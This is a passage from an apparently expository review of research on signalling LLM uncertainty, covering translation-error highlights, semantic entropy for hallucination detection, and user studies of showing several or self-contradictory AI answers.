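| | No highlights | Uncertainty | Detector | Consensus |
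|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors with a highlight | – | 100% | 62% | 65% |
| Planted errors that translators edited | 44% | 60% | 60% | 63% |

Translators with highlights edited more of the planted errors than those without, by 16 to 19 percentage points. This is the study's best evidence that highlights help, and it concerns the errors that matter most. But highlighting all 13 errors led to no more corrections than highlighting about 8. Even when every planted error was highlighted, professionals left four in ten unedited.

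Marks on the errors themselves can't explain the whole gain. Nobody without highlights corrected one particular wrong acronym, but 58% of those with consensus highlights did, even though it wasn't marked in either language. A mark elsewhere in the passage may have made them look more closely, or they may have been more careful translators. The uncertainty highlights did mark the missing "no", but only two of the six people who had them fixed it, compared with three of the six without highlights.

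The uncertainty measure's perfect detection rate is also less impressive than it looks. Sarti and colleagues inserted the errors by hand before they computed the highlights, so the model was scoring words it hadn't generated, which are likely to get low or unstable probabilities. A model's own mistakes should be harder to detect, because they are words to which it gave a relatively high probability. Planted errors are therefore a good way to measure whether people notice a known mistake, but they overstate the accuracy of any signal based on the model's own probabilities.

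### What the translators thought

The 18 translators who worked with highlights rated their usefulness 2.2 out of 5 on average. Most denied that the highlights had influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several described the highlights as "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Even the consensus highlights were rated only 2.0, compared with 2.7 for the uncertainty highlights. In the study with company documents, by contrast, annotators preferred explanations that brought no measurable benefit.

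The translators may not have noticed the benefit, which was about two more planted errors corrected per person in a task of some 6,800 words. They also saw many highlights on words they considered correct. Some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because the highlights missed so many errors. That is sensible when the highlights are unreliable, but it means the highlights can't save them time.

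### Other readers and newer translation models

Highlights also failed to help people who couldn't read the translation at all. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, showed 73 English speakers 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, half of them faulty. Participants had to decide whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They decided once without help and once with one of four aids:

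- Highlights on the Spanish text, from the same detector as in the translator study
- A short assessment written by a language model
- A translation of the Spanish back into English
- A table of questions about the text, with answers based on the English original and on the Spanish translated back into English

The table helped most, and the highlights were the only aid that didn't significantly improve decisions. English speakers can't judge a highlighted Spanish word, but the table lets them compare two answers in English and see whether the meaning has changed.

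The signals may work less well on translations by large language models than on those by NLLB, a dedicated translation model. In their follow-up, Sarti and colleagues also tested Aya, a 35-billion-parameter language model, on texts where annotators had marked only about 5% of the tokens as wrong. Raw token probability reached an average precision of 0.08, and the best version of the detector reached 0.16. They couldn't use the variance measure because Aya has no dropout.

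*Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in automatic scores for whole translations. The scores correlated somewhat better with later quality measurements for dedicated translation models (0.49) than for large language models (0.43). NLLB ranked second by these scores, although its final quality was middling to low. Editors saw the scores when choosing a translation to start from, but often overrode them and picked one by a language model.

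## Semantic entropy as a measure of disagreement in meaning

Highlights based on token probability often mark harmless choices of wording, as they did with "def" in the Codex study. Semantic entropy is a score designed to measure how much a model's answers differ in meaning, regardless of wording.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, using the example of a model that might write either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". The probability is split between the two sentences, but that split doesn't reflect any uncertainty about the answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, refined the method and tested it more widely.

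### From ten answers to one score

The software first asks the model the same question several times, usually ten. Alternative answers rarely appear at a low temperature, and a high temperature causes mistakes that the model would normally avoid. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, while the Nature study used 1 and found that such details mattered little.

Next, the software groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital" do. The software attaches the question to each answer, because the word "Canberra" alone implies nothing. A language model checks whether the first answer implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, then repeats the check with the answers swapped. To reduce computation, the software compares each new answer with only one member of each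 existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

Finally, the software estimates the probability $P(c)$ of each group $c$ and applies the entropy formula to groups instead of tokens:

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

The simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, just counts answers. Suppose the weak model from the earlier example gives ten differently worded answers about the capital of Australia.

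| City named | Answers | Share $P$ | $-P \ln P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy | | | 0.90 |

If the software compared wordings, each answer would form its own group and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The entropy would be just as high if all ten answers named Canberra in different words, but grouping them by meaning reduces it to 0. Ten answers that all name Sydney also score 0, and Farquhar warned in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

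The other version weights each answer by its token probabilities. To avoid penalising long answers, Farquhar and colleagues average each answer's logprobs, as the medical heatmap did within words. They then add up the resulting probabilities in each group and divide by the total for all groups. For example, if two answers name Canberra, with averaged probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and two name Sydney, with 0.3 and 0.2, the sums are 1.5 and 0.5. These are 75% and 25% of the total, which gives an entropy of 0.56. Counting answers would give 50% each and an entropy of 0.69. In the Nature study, the two versions detected errors about equally well.

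Both versions give each question a single score, so in the example with ten answers the score is 0.90 whether the user sees "Canberra" or "Sydney". The score also depends on how many different meanings the samples contain. An even split between two cities scores only 0.69, although each city then has just half of the samples, while the most common answer in the example has six in ten. The share of samples that agree with a particular answer may be more useful to someone who wants to know about that answer.

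### How well it found errors in older models

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar tested the method on the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model from 2022. Ten sampled answers to a trivia question had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a passage that the model could read. Just counting the distinct meanings gave AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66, respectively.

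The Nature study tested six open chat models, versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia, Wikipedia facts, Google searches, life sciences and simple maths problems. Farquhar and colleagues asked for answers in full sentences. They withheld the passages that came with some questions because the models made too few errors to study when they had the passages. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

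| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, with the sampled alternatives in view | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The classifier did even worse on collections it hadn't trained on. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training on labelled errors.

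Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another run may give a different one. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutant protein and sometimes a similar one. The AUROC in the table counts all wrong answers, including those that a model repeats every time, so the researchers regard it as a lower limit on how well the method detects confabulations. But readers need a warning about both kinds of error, so this AUROC is the relevant figure for a display.

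Much of the advantage over plain entropy may come from certain kinds of question. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports results for another small model, Gemma-7B, on the same five collections. Semantic entropy beat plain entropy by only 0.006 to 0.031 on four of them. On the fifth, which contains life-science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.842 and plain entropy scored 0.678. Grouping answers by meaning should help most when a model can phrase an answer in many ways, and it can't help much when the answer is a number or a name.

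### Checking a biography claim by claim

A biography makes many claims, so two versions of it will seldom imply each other. Regenerating a single sentence doesn't help much, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about their job. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a language model split each text into single claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, then gave three new short answers to each question. For each question, the researchers computed the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions.

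A question's score ranges from 0, when all four answers agree, to ln 4 (about 1.39), when all four differ. The software also assigned the maximum score when more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

The test covered 150 claims about 21 little-known people, and 45 of the claims were wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true or asking it ten times while showing it the new answers. The second method did slightly better than semantic entropy only when the software withheld more than about a fifth of the claims. According to Farquhar and colleagues, most of the procedure's errors came from poorly targeted questions.

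Another weakness of using the score for highlighting is that it doesn't show which answer disagrees with the others. If all three new answers agree with each other and contradict the claim on the page, the four answers form groups of three and one, and the entropy is 0.56. The entropy is also 0.56 if two of the new answers support the claim and one contradicts it, although the claim is much more likely to be wrong in the first case.

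A version in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) requires less computation but can be even more misleading. It samples 25 complete answers, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of these three groups. A claim that all 25 answers contradict therefore scores 0, the same as a claim that they all support.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) avoids this problem. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), it samples further answers and measures how much they contradict each sentence of the original. A sentence that eight of ten new answers contradict gets a worse score than one that only two contradict. Because the method scores the sentences users read, it is a more natural basis for highlights, and nobody has to write questions.

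A later variant, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes an even simpler check that scores each word by how often it, or a word with a very similar meaning, occurs across the samples. An invented name that appears in only one sample would stand out, but the wrong "after" in the dupilumab answer probably wouldn't, because "after" is common in any text about a sequence of events.

### Newer models and less tidy questions

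Semantic entropy has less of an advantage in recent tests. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) compared several signals on seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples per question, had an average AUROC of 0.741, about the same as the 0.745 for the confidence percentage that a model wrote beside a single answer. Semantic entropy was somewhat better for deciding which answers to withhold, with an average accuracy over all possible cut-offs of 0.899, compared with 0.877 for the stated percentage.

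All the questions were multiple choice, so the answers varied little in wording and grouping them by meaning could make little difference. Token probability can work well by itself on such questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o's token probabilities on medical licensing exams.

Pandey and colleagues were arguing for a signal of their own that needs no repeated sampling. They count hedges such as "maybe" in the model's written reasoning, relative to phrases such as "let me check", and combine this with the stated percentage. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.790. When the reasoning contained no hedges, the answer was right 96% of the time, compared with about 80% overall, although one of the seven models almost never produced reasoning without a hedge. The reasoning may therefore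 show hesitation that the finished answer leaves out.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used five models, including GPT-4.1, and 539 free-text questions. Each question had three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several right answers, and one with so much context removed that nobody could answer it without asking what was meant. The table shows how well three signals ranked the answers, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

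| | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

A model asked to name a desert animal may say "camel" in one run and "scorpion" in the next. The entropy is high even though both answers are right. With ambiguous questions, models often committed to one answer when they should have asked for clarification, and the uncertainty signals for these answers tended to be too low. A chatbot isn't told which kind of question it is getting, so a warning based on entropy will sometimes mark a matter of choice as a likely error.

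Sampling and grouping answers improved on the probability of a single answer by only about 0.01, as the top two rows show. The gap was much larger in the Nature study, perhaps partly because models had to answer in full sentences, which gave them more ways to word the same fact.

### Errors in the grouping

Semantic entropy depends on the software grouping the answers correctly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar checked 300 answers by hand and found the grouping right for 92.7% of trivia answers and 95.5% of answers about a passage. Most of those answers were short, which makes them easier to group.

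Some mistakes follow from the definition, which gives two answers the same meaning only if each implies the other. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software formed two groups and treated a right answer as a confabulation. If one answer in three gives only the year, the entropy is 0.64, nearly as high as for an even split between two contradictory answers. Mutual implication counts both added details and contradictions as disagreement, although added details were far more reliable than contradictions in the eyewitness study by Krix and colleagues.

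For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule: two answers match if either implies the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", even though those two dates contradict each other. The software compares each new answer with only one member of each group, so the grouping can depend on the order of the answers. If "1998" comes first, all three answers form one group. Otherwise, they form two groups.

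Longer answers are even harder to group, because each is likely to contain a detail that the others lack. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found that the number of groups correlated strongly (0.83) with the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Once every answer has its own group, the counting version gives every question the same maximum score, so it can't rank the questions. The paper therefore measures how similar each pair of answers is instead of only whether they match. Another method, kernel language entropy, also avoids fixed groups. It uses a network of the implications between answers, as *SENECA* (2026) explains.

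Other researchers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) puts two answers in the same group if their similarity exceeds 0.75, a cut-off chosen with the help of native speakers so that the method would work across languages. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* also replaces the implication test with embeddings. Comparing embeddings takes much less computation, but similar texts don't always agree. "Significant differences" and "no significant differences", one of the planted errors in the translation study, share nearly all their words and might end up in the same group.

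### The cost of asking again

Taking ten samples means generating ten answers to every question besides the one the user reads. In 2024, when a typical answer was short, Gal called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, in another University of Oxford announcement. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before each answer, and they would have to do this for all ten samples. Checking the biographies took even more answers, with 18 short ones for each claim. At about seven claims per biography, nearly 130 extra answers were needed to check a paragraph of about 440 characters.

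Grouping sampled answers by meaning can cost more than generating them. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 questions about medical images, sampling 15 answers per question. For GPT-4o, the samples cost about $0.11 per question, and using the same model to group them cost another $0.61. If all the requests ran in parallel, the process took about six seconds, twice as long as a single answer.

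They tested every pair of the 15 answers in both directions, which takes 210 checks. The Nature study instead compared each new answer with one member of each group. That method would take only 28 checks if all the answers agreed, cutting the cost of grouping to about $0.08, but it would still take 210 if they all differed.

Taking fewer samples saves money but makes the score less reliable. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 69% will name it in all five of five samples about 16% of the time, and the score will then be 0 despite the uncertainty. With ten samples, this happens about 2% of the time. Better estimation methods can partly make up for having fewer samples. *SENECA* estimates how much probability belongs to meanings that haven't appeared yet. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate, which combines the samples with prior assumptions, and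 matches the usual performance with 41% fewer answers on average.

Once trained, a semantic entropy probe needs no extra sampled answers. Kossen and colleagues proposed these probes in 2024, and *ShED-HD* (2025) describes how they work. A developer computes semantic entropy in the usual way for many questions and labels each score as high or low. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the model's internal activations during a single answer. Since the labels come from the sampled answers, nobody has to mark which answers are true.

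*SEReDeEP* (2025) estimates that using a probe loses about 10% of precision. Because a probe only learns to imitate semantic entropy, it will also tend to miss mistakes that the model makes consistently. A probe needs access to the model's activations, but for open models and companies that run their own, it could make scoring every answer practical.

### A score, a colour or a refusal

No user study seems to have shown people semantic entropy scores. The closest experiments, by Mei and colleagues and by Kamei and colleagues, used other signals. We therefore can't tell from an AUROC of 0.79 whether seeing the scores would help readers catch more errors. In the medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues, even an informative score didn't help the people who saw it.

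The simplest display would be the entropy itself, but few readers would know what 0.90 means. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which turns 0.90 into 0.39. This is not a 39% chance of error, though readers may take it for one. With twenty samples split in the same proportions, the score would be 0.30, because the maximum is higher. A developer could instead show the share of past answers with similar scores that were wrong. A statement such as "6 of 10 answers named Canberra" might be even easier to understand, and it refers to the answer on the screen.

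Colour would work for a short answer, where one score covers everything, but a longer text needs the claim-by-claim procedure. As in the earlier IBM comparison of designs, participants in *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) preferred text with every phrase coloured, and seeing the scores increased their trust. That extra trust could do harm if the colours came from semantic entropy, because a false claim that the model repeats in every sample would get the most reassuring colour. The cut-off for a warning is also unsettled, and some of the people Mei and colleagues interviewed wanted to set it themselves.

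Of the three uses, researchers have tested only refusal in any detail, and they did so without users. Wienholt and colleagues had their software withhold the answer whenever the semantic entropy was above a cut-off. The table shows the results on 706 questions with the stricter of their two cut-offs. The last two rows are calculated from their counts.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 52% | 55% |
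| Questions still answered | 47% | 71% |
| Accuracy on those | 76% | 68% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 77% | 50% |
| Right answers withheld | 30% | 12% |

The paper prints 63.8% instead of 68% for GPT-4.1, but its figures for the two sets of images add up to 68.3%, so the 3 and the 8 are probably swapped.

If the software had shown a warning instead of refusing, 70% of the warnings for GPT-4o and 78% of those for GPT-4.1 would have been correct. That is far better than most of the highlights in earlier studies, but these models were wrong about half the time. If GPT-4.1 had been wrong on only 5% of questions, and the software had caught the same proportion of errors with the same rate of false alarms, about 18% of the warnings would have been correct.

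The cut-off can also lead the software to withhold an answer that has more support than one it would show. Wienholt and colleagues used logarithms to base 10, so their cut-off of 0.3 corresponds to 0.69 on the scale used here. If nine of the 15 samples gave one answer and six gave another, the software would show the majority answer. If eleven agreed and the other four split evenly between two alternatives, it would withhold the answer. Requiring a minimum share of samples to agree would avoid this.

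Wienholt and colleagues suggest that a hospital system could either withhold unstable answers or attach the score for the radiologist to consider. They leave it to future user studies to test whether frequent refusals would make doctors trust the system more or stop using it. They also ask whether doctors would rely too much on the remaining answers. About a quarter of those were wrong for GPT-4o and nearly a third for GPT-4.1.

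## Showing several answers side by side

The radiology software sampled 15 answers to each question but would show a doctor at most one. If it showed several, doctors could see for themselves where the answers differ, which they can't learn from a semantic entropy score. But they would also have more to read and would have to decide which answer to believe.

### How two answers to one question differ

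Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, began by looking at how much ChatGPT's answers vary. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 20 questions from a collection that tests common misconceptions, each in two separate conversations. In one conversation they then rephrased the question, and in the other they asked whether the answer was correct. They compared the resulting 60 pairs of answers and found five kinds of difference.

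| Kind of difference | What differs |
|---|---|
| Main answer | The answers contradict each other, for example by naming China or the United States as the biggest spender on international tourism |
| Content of details | The main answer is the same but the supporting details are different |
| Number of details | One answer makes extra points |
| Depth of details | Both make the same points, but one explains some of them further |
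| Paraphrase | Only the wording is different |

Only a difference in the main answer always means that two answers contradict each other. The most common kind of difference was paraphrase, so someone who reads two answers will often find the same content reworded or some added detail. A reader who took every difference as a warning would doubt a lot of correct text.

### Passages that disagree about Nobel prizes

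For their main experiment, Lee and colleagues chose contradictions in the main answer. They asked 252 people in Britain and the United States which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed the correct answer, the United Kingdom.

Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT the question repeatedly until they had one passage that named the United Kingdom and one that named Germany. They edited both by hand, cutting each to a single paragraph of at most 180 words and changing the details to match, so that one credited British universities and the other German ones. ChatGPT then paraphrased both passages, which gave three versions of each.

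Participants first answered the question unaided. They then read one, two or three passages, without being allowed to search for more information. Eighteen people saw each of the 14 possible arrangements of right and wrong passages, so 36 read one passage, 72 read two and 144 read three. Afterwards, participants answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability on a seven-point scale.

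People who saw conflicting passages thought less of the AI, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The effect on comprehension is less clear. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and the benefit that Lee and colleagues report appears only in a regression that tries to hold other influences constant, including the share of passages that were right and whether a right one came first. By this estimate, conflict raised comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations. In separate regressions, the benefit was statistically significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

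### Two passages or three

Lee and colleagues suggest that people shown three passages went with the majority answer and ignored the passage that disagreed. One participant felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages." The extra text may also have led people to skim. At 240 words a minute, three full-length passages take more than two minutes to read, compared with 45 seconds for one.

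Both explanations are plausible, but the difference may come from the regression. Two passages conflict only when exactly one of them is right, so no readers had the same share of right passages without a conflict to serve as a comparison. If people with conflicting passages did better than people who saw only wrong ones, that may be because they had seen the right answer. The regression for all participants together has the same flaw, because the share of right passages always determines whether there is a conflict.

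The regression for three passages avoids this problem because it controls only for whether the majority was right, so it can compare people who read three passages naming the United Kingdom with people who read two naming the United Kingdom and one naming Germany. It showed no significant benefit from conflict between passages.

A simulation by Lee and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. They reweighted their data to estimate results for models of different accuracy. Reading two passages led to better comprehension than reading one at every accuracy from 50% to 98%, and the advantage grew as accuracy rose. But if a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, two of its answers will conflict only about 4% of the time. The estimated advantage at that level must therefore come almost entirely from the 18 people who read two correct passages and saw no conflict.

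Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. Two answers take less time to read than three, but the study is weak evidence that they improve comprehension more.

A later experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), found that in two of three tasks, people made more accurate decisions with three AI advisers than with one. The 260 participants, all in Japan, predicted incomes, reoffending or the outcome of speed dates, with advice from one, three or five advisers. The advisers were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and each was right in 70% of cases. GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning behind their predictions. In the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% with one adviser to 73.7% with three.

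Five advisers helped no more than three, and when the five split three to two, people's decisions were not significantly better than before they saw the advice. Three advisers may have helped because the majority answer of several models is often more accurate than a single model's answer, rather than because people had learned to spot errors.

### Doubting right and wrong answers alike

Both studies recorded how often people switched to the AI majority's answer after first giving a different one. This shows whether disagreement made them doubt wrong answers more than correct ones. The table covers people who saw three passages or advisers.

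| Switched to the majority's answer | Right, all agreed | Right, one dissented | Wrong, all agreed | Wrong, one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel prizes (Lee and colleagues) | 92% | 71% | 89% | 69% |
| Income (Tsuchiya and Baba) | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Speed dates | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

In the Nobel study, a dissenting passage lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Each percentage is based on only 9 to 38 people, but there is no sign that readers could tell which passage was wrong. The passages were equally well written and gave matching reasons, so readers had little basis for choosing between them. Some participants said they picked the passage that seemed more logical or fluent.

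The advisers' disagreements arose naturally, yet the pattern is similar. Dissent lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 33 to 39 points and of right advice by 22 to 44 points. In two of the tasks, the drop was larger for wrong advice. But people who had first disagreed with the majority ended up no more accurate when one adviser dissented, and in the income task they were significantly less accurate (51% compared with 57%). These comparisons are between different cases, and the cases where advisers disagree are probably harder.

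*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same result from a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers fixed their analysis plan before collecting data. The experiment split an AI's advice by type of input so people could see whether the parts agreed. The displays changed how often people followed the AI but hardly changed how well they told its right advice from its wrong advice.

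General distrust of this kind can still help if sampled answers conflict more often when the model is wrong, but that difference isn't always enough. Suppose someone disagrees with an AI on 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the AI is right on 80 of them. Its sampled answers conflict on 12 of the 20 it gets wrong and on 16 of the 80 it gets right. If seeing a conflict makes the person 25 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer, on average they avoid 3 errors but reject 4 right answers. They get one more question wrong overall, even though conflicts were three times as likely when the AI was wrong.

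If the AI were right on only 50 of the questions, with the same rates of conflict, the person would on average avoid 7.5 errors and reject 2.5 right answers. Doubting every conflicted answer to the same degree improves accuracy only if more than half of those answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues chose how often each combination of passages appeared, so their experiment can't show whether most conflicted answers would be wrong in practice.

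### Ten answers from GPT-4

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) describes a study in which 19 people, nearly all graduate students at the researchers' university, saw unedited samples from GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. Each person was given one of four questions: who invented the light bulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, a logic riddle, or a request for advice on work-life balance. Everyone saw the answers to their question in three forms: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour.

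After each display, participants filled in standard questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed. The display had no significant effect on any of these measures, but the study could easily have missed an effect because it had so few participants, spread over such different questions. Participants also began with a low tendency to see human qualities in machines, which left little room for a reduction.

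The interviews suggest that opposite effects may have cancelled each other out. One person said of the conflicting answers to the riddle, "okay, it has no idea what it's talking about." Another saw the varied answers about the light bulb as a sign of broad knowledge. One dismissed the output as "word salad", while another gave it the top rating for being lifelike because the answers differed. A third pointed out that a person would also vary their reply if asked the same question ten times. Showing several answers therefore doesn't reliably stop people from treating a model as a person.

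Agreement between answers strongly reassured people. One participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Such trust would make an error that appeared in every answer harder to catch. In the Nobel study, too, people nearly always followed the three passages when they agreed, and did so just as readily when all three were wrong.

In the riddle, Keira and Clarissa each have a brother and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The one with an elder brother must be Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers printed in the paper open by naming Keira, so a reader who went with the majority would get it wrong. Five of those eight go on to say that Keira's brother must be younger than she is, so a careful reader could have rejected those five without seeing any other answers.

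It's unclear how carefully participants read. They had up to two minutes for one answer and only four for ten. Swoopes and colleagues expected ten answers to be more work, but workload ratings didn't rise, and they suggest this may be because participants didn't fully engage with the text. The coloured highlights helped some participants scan the answers but made no measurable difference overall. They marked what the answers had in common, so readers still had to find contradictions themselves.

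The study measured what people said about the system and didn't test whether they caught more errors. People's opinions of a system don't always match how they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that sets the claims in an AI's answer beside evidence from research papers. The interface significantly lowered its 26 users' stated trust in the model, but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model's output.

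### A contradiction inside one answer

The closest test of the ordinary human cue involves a single answer that contradicts itself, as several of the riddle answers did. It comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also led the earlier experiment on hedges in medical answers. The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT-4o while thinking aloud. Participants accepted ChatGPT's first reply in 9 of the 13 cases where it was wrong.

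The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19. Some said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

Contradictions prompted some people to investigate. One participant had to decide whether Tesla launched its first car before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the contradiction, asked about the individual facts in three more rounds and reached the right answer.

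In the preregistered main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with the help of prepared AI replies, half of which were wrong. Replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Participants could open the links but not search the web. The questions were hard, since fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered any given question correctly.

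| Gave the same answer as the AI | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, a selective distrust that the dissenting passages did not produce.

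Kim and colleagues noticed that 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, followed by figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

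When the AI gave a wrong answer, 83.3% of responses matched it if the explanation was consistent, compared with 69.7% if the explanation contradicted itself (p = 0.002) and about 73% if there was no explanation. A visible contradiction therefore removed the extra overreliance that an explanation causes, but most responses still repeated the error. Ratings of how well the AI had justified its answer fell only from 5.59 to 5.13 out of 7 when the explanation contradicted itself.

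These contradictions also gave readers more information than conflicting passages do. Anyone who compared the two percentages for skin and lungs had a reason to doubt the answer and also learned the right one. Readers in the Nobel study learned that one passage was wrong, but not which one. This difference may be why the contradictions in explanations helped people give more right answers.

The evidence is limited because the contradictions weren't assigned at random. They occurred in the explanations for three questions, and people may have been more inclined to doubt the AI on those questions anyway. ChatGPT produced the contradictions itself, but Kim and colleagues had obtained the wrong answers by asking it why a wrong answer was correct. A model that has to defend an assigned answer may contradict itself more often than one that makes its own mistake, although they judged the results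 similar to ChatGPT's replies to the plain question.

The experiment also didn't test how a contradiction affects trust in a right answer, because no right answer had one. If that is typical, checking explanations for contradictions would raise few false alarms but miss many wrong answers. With a hit rate of 25% and no false alarms, the AUROC would be only about 0.63, but almost every warning would be worth heeding. Twelve right answers are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions, which would help readers who overlook them.

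### Extra time where the answer is wrong

Sources, like a second answer, can contradict the first answer, but the model didn't write them, so they may not repeat its mistakes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the links led to real and relevant pages, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI's answer when a source contradicted it.

When answers came without explanations, adding sources made people spend about 11 seconds longer on a question if the AI was right and 30 seconds longer if it was wrong. Most of the extra time therefore went to the answers that needed checking. Reading three full passages for every question takes extra time whether or not the AI made an error.

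Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, most people who opened a source still answered incorrectly, though they were right more often than those who didn't (37% vs. 24%). Some of this gap may exist because more careful people open more links.

The best display also depends on how accurate the model is. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown sources alone, and the most right answers when shown sources with an explanation. Based on the figures in the table, adding the explanation gives people more right answers overall once the AI is right on more than about 57% of questions. Most current systems would exceed that on everyday questions, although the calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better model.

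Software can also save reading time by showing alternatives only when the model is unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using GPT-5-mini on the questions where it was least confident. They showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The majority answer among several people was correct on 38.3% of questions, compared with 28.4% without help and 37.7% for the model alone.

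Most of the gain came on questions the model answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it answered incorrectly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Showing two answers with explanations mainly helped people adopt correct suggestions and did much less to help them catch errors.

Xu and colleagues also found that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. In the Nobel study, people did worse on the main question when a wrong passage came first. Placing answers side by side doesn't make people weigh them equally, so if the model's top answer is wrong and comes first, the error will be harder to catch.

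## Merging several answers into one text that shows where they differ

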